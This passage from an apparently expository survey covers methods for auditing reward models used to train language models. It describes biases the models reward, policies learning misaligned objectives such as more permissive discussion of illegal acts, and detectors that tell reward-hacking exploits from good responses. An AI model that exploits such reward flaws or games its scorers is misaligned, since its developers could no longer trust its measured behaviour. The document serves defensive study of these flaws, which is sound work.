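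To measure recall, the researchers planted biases by adding a bonus to the scores of responses with lists, section headers or openings such as "Sure", then added random noise. The step that suggests features could name the planted feature even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did best when the feature was common in the sampled responses but also often absent. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, and the test left out the later rounds of variation, which might find rarer features. The full search found biases in 7 of the 20 topics, and the researchers think it probably missed some. They also say a policy may never learn a bias found this way, because the reference policy may rarely write such text.

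*RewardExplainer* trains a model to suggest the features, using the results of earlier edits as feedback. A suggestion succeeds if edits in both directions change the score as expected. On three reward models, the best trained explainers succeeded with fewer than half of their suggestions (41% to 48%), compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o.

Testing reward models on a fixed list of input alterations makes them easier to compare. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 models this way. One Skywork model based on Llama had significant weaknesses for eight of ten kinds of alteration, and another based on Gemma had none.

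### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma. At an endpoint with no KL penalty, a policy limited to one-token answers would give the top-scoring token, so this method finds that endpoint exactly without training a policy.

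It also finds the lowest-scoring answers, which a trained policy would avoid. For one small model, these included a word for Black people, alongside words such as "killers" and "massacres". In a separate test, the reward models ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had compared. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may have taught the models to avoid such terms regardless of context. A sweep could easily miss this, because a policy that never mentions a group can still write fluent answers with nothing visibly wrong.

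The method also provides evidence on typicality bias in reward models, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured the bias only in annotators' ratings. Eight of the ten models scored common words significantly higher than rare ones as answers to this prompt. Common words tend to be more positive, and five models still favored them when the researchers controlled for that. With the same control, eight models favored common words when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

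Scoring every longer answer would take far too much compute, so the researchers searched for high-scoring ones by swapping tokens one at a time, guided by the reward model's gradient. The search found ungrammatical strings with high scores, including one that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Ordinary training would rarely produce such a string because the reference policy gives it almost no probability. The results for one-word answers are similarly limited, because it is unclear how a preference for single words affects a policy that writes whole paragraphs under a KL penalty.

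The same approach can help trace a bias to its source. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reward models based on Llama scored words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while those based on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, and it was already present in the word probabilities of the pretrained language models. If all the rewards in a sweep have the same base model, they could share a bias like this, and comparing policies across weightings wouldn't reveal it.

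### Inferring the reward from training checkpoints

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that analyzes a finished training run using the reward and several checkpoints of the policy. A language model compares answers to the same prompts across checkpoints and suggests objectives that could explain the changes, such as giving more detail. Another model scores the answers on each suggested objective. Obj-Disco uses a weighted sum of these scores to predict the real reward. It adds the objective that most improves the prediction, then repeats the process on prompts where the prediction is still poor.

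To test the result, the researchers trained new policies on the weighted sum, and these earned over 90% of the original policies' average reward. That figure is hard to interpret for reward models trained on comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary. If a new policy averages 2 points and the original averages 4, the new policy earns 50% of the original's reward, but adding 10 points to every score raises this to 12/14, or 86%.

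A test with people is more informative. Participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the most similar of four other answers. They chose the answer from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 36% of the time, the one from the best rival method's policy 27% of the time, and the one from the model without reward training 21% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the objectives capture part of what the policy learned, but far from all of it.

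One of their case studies is close to an endpoint of the published fronts for HH-RLHF. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Ray2333's helpfulness scorer alone, using prompts from the harmlessness data. In one trial, Obj-Disco reported that training had encouraged specific advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and more permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts (0.08). It reported at least one misaligned objective in 59% of 34 trials. Asking a language model for all the objectives at once never produced a misaligned one. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives produced at least one in 44% of trials, but the difference from Obj-Disco could be due to chance.

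The permissiveness could come from giving harmlessness no weight in this run, rather than from a flaw in the helpfulness scorer. The results also varied between trials. In another trial, Obj-Disco reported that training had reduced the endorsement of illegal activities.

The intermediate checkpoints seem to matter. Obj-Disco found critical misaligned behaviour in three of four trials with them, but in only one of four when it used just the first and last checkpoints. Even with every checkpoint, the method can only describe changes that happened in that run, so it can't reveal a reward flaw that the policy never exploited.

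### Imitating the reward with a written rubric

Gaebler and colleagues could read the weights of their reward directly because they started from written criteria. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that produces written criteria for a reward model that has none. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. A judge model applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the rubric's reward is higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.

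The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one that learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users' model ranked relevant, usable content above accuracy, describing such content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for a confident tone and a possible penalty for refusing to guess. The rubric for the experts' model penalised invented details and favoured short, direct answers. The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the difference between the rubrics may not be entirely due to the groups' preferences.

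A third reward model compared web pages with the same content but different designs. Its rubric ranked visual layout above whether the page worked. In one example, it preferred a page with broken buttons because the page looked better.

Rubrics for the ordinary users' model were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs, which leaves roughly a quarter of the choices unexplained. A narrow flaw, such as the preference for triple spaces, could account for some of them. ARGO also learns from ordinary pairs of answers, so its rubric may not describe how the reward model scores text from a policy trained against that model. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing a criterion and training on the new rubric would change a policy as intended.

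### When a policy leaves too few failures to judge

A developer might instead test a scorer on outputs from the policy being trained. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show how this can go wrong as the policy improves. In their setup, success requires meeting two conditions, F and M. For a maths problem, F could be that the final answer is in a box and M that it is correct. The developer uses AUC to measure how well a scorer for F predicts overall success. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect result is 1 and chance is 0.5.

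Let q be the share of failures that meet F and fail only on M. Then

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross.

A_own is the AUC for separating successes from outputs that fail F, which is what the scorer is meant to do. A_cross is the AUC for separating successes from outputs that meet F but fail M. An exact scorer for F has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 0.5, because it gives the same score to every output that meets F. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

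As the policy learns to satisfy F, most remaining failures concern M, and q rises towards 1. In an engine-design task where F was feasibility, the exact scorer's AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.515 during training, which means q rose from about 0.33 to 0.97. On maths problems with boxed answers, the AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.519. The scorer was perfect throughout, but a developer watching its AUC would think it had become useless.

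This check can favour a worse scorer. In the engine task, a learned scorer had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519. At q = 0.97, its AUC was 0.532, higher than the exact scorer's 0.515, because its scores contained a little information about M. The exact scorer would have had the higher AUC if q had been below 0.64.

Retraining the scorer in response can make it less accurate. In a third task, F was a limit on the time and memory that a heart-signal program could use. Scorers that had been perfect on the original policy's outputs were retrained on the improved policy's outputs, with overall success as the label. Their AUC for F on the original outputs fell to between 0.52 and 0.91. When Cieślak and Łubiński used F itself as the label and mixed the original policy's outputs back into the training data, the AUC stayed at 1.00.

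A sweep might help, because policies trained with little weight on F should fail it more often. This is an inference from the formula, since Cieślak and Łubiński didn't study weight sweeps. If two policies have failure shares q₁ and q₂ and AUCs A₁ and A₂, and if A_own and A_cross are the same for both, then

A_own = (q₂A₁ − q₁A₂)/(q₂ − q₁).

For the exact scorer in the engine task, this gives (0.97 × 0.833 − 0.334 × 0.515)/(0.97 − 0.334) = 1, as it should.

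The paper's identification result assumes that the scores within each kind of failure keep the same distribution, and Cieślak and Łubiński warn against assuming this across checkpoints of a policy. In one of their cases, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821. A sweep deliberately changes the policies' behaviour, so it would probably break the assumption too. In an invented example, A_own is 0.95 for a policy with q = 0.3 but only 0.80 for one with q = 0.9, because the few remaining failures of F are harder to spot. If A_cross is 0.5 for both, the AUCs are 0.815 and 0.53, and the formula gives an A_own of 0.96. The developer would conclude that the scorer was still excellent, although it was much worse on the second policy's failures.

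It would be safer to use the sweep only as a source of failures. The developer would collect outputs that fail F from policies that put little weight on F, have people label them, and test the scorer on them directly. This test doesn't require the distributions to match, but it measures only how well the scorer handles those particular failures. Any failures that remain at the endpoint for F would have to be labeled separately.

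### Choosing a method

| Suspected flaw | Method to try first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards a known feature, such as length | Edit that feature alone | Features nobody has thought of |
| Unknown bias in ordinary text | Automated search | Features that are rare in the samples |
| Bias against particular words or groups | Score every one-word answer | Biases that depend on context |
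| Wrong priorities, such as confidence over accuracy | Learn a rubric that imitates the reward | Narrow flaws |
| Habit learned in one training run | Compare checkpoints | Flaws that the run didn't exploit |
| Exploit that appears only under training, or a harmful interaction between rewards | Weight sweep | Flaws that cause no visible change |

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives the strongest argument for training policies as part of an audit. Suppose a developer tries to remove one bias from a reward model, then tests the model on a fixed set of responses. The correction may have removed the bias, replaced it with another, or gone too far. The paper proves that all three outcomes can produce identical results on the fixed set, even if the developer knows the true reward. The developer can tell them apart by optimising policies against the reward model from before and after the change, then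 measuring several features of the policies' responses.

The same paper shows the problem in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a penalty on length. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice benchmark wouldn't have revealed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. This check needs only a few training runs or best-of-n samples rather than a full sweep, preferably from at least two reference policies.

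*HERALD* also combines direct tests with training. It makes paired edits to search records to find rule violations that raise the reward, adds a penalty for the violation, and trains policies with and without that penalty. The policies trained with the penalty used better evidence.

Detectors can also learn from examples produced during training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compared 500 good responses with 500 exploits, all chosen for their high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor, which uses the reward model's activations, gave the good responses an average score of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which was given only the text, gave average scores of 0.78 and 0.34.

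A developer can find some harmful interactions between rewards without training. The automated search needs only scores, so it can run on a weighted sum as easily as on a single reward. For example, it could find a vague answer that scores 0.8 on both helpfulness and harmlessness and outscores other answers at equal weights, if the reference policy sometimes writes such answers. If the policy writes them only after training on the weighted sum, the developer has to train with those weights to see them. Obj-Disco could then use the checkpoints from that run to help identify what the combined reward had encouraged.
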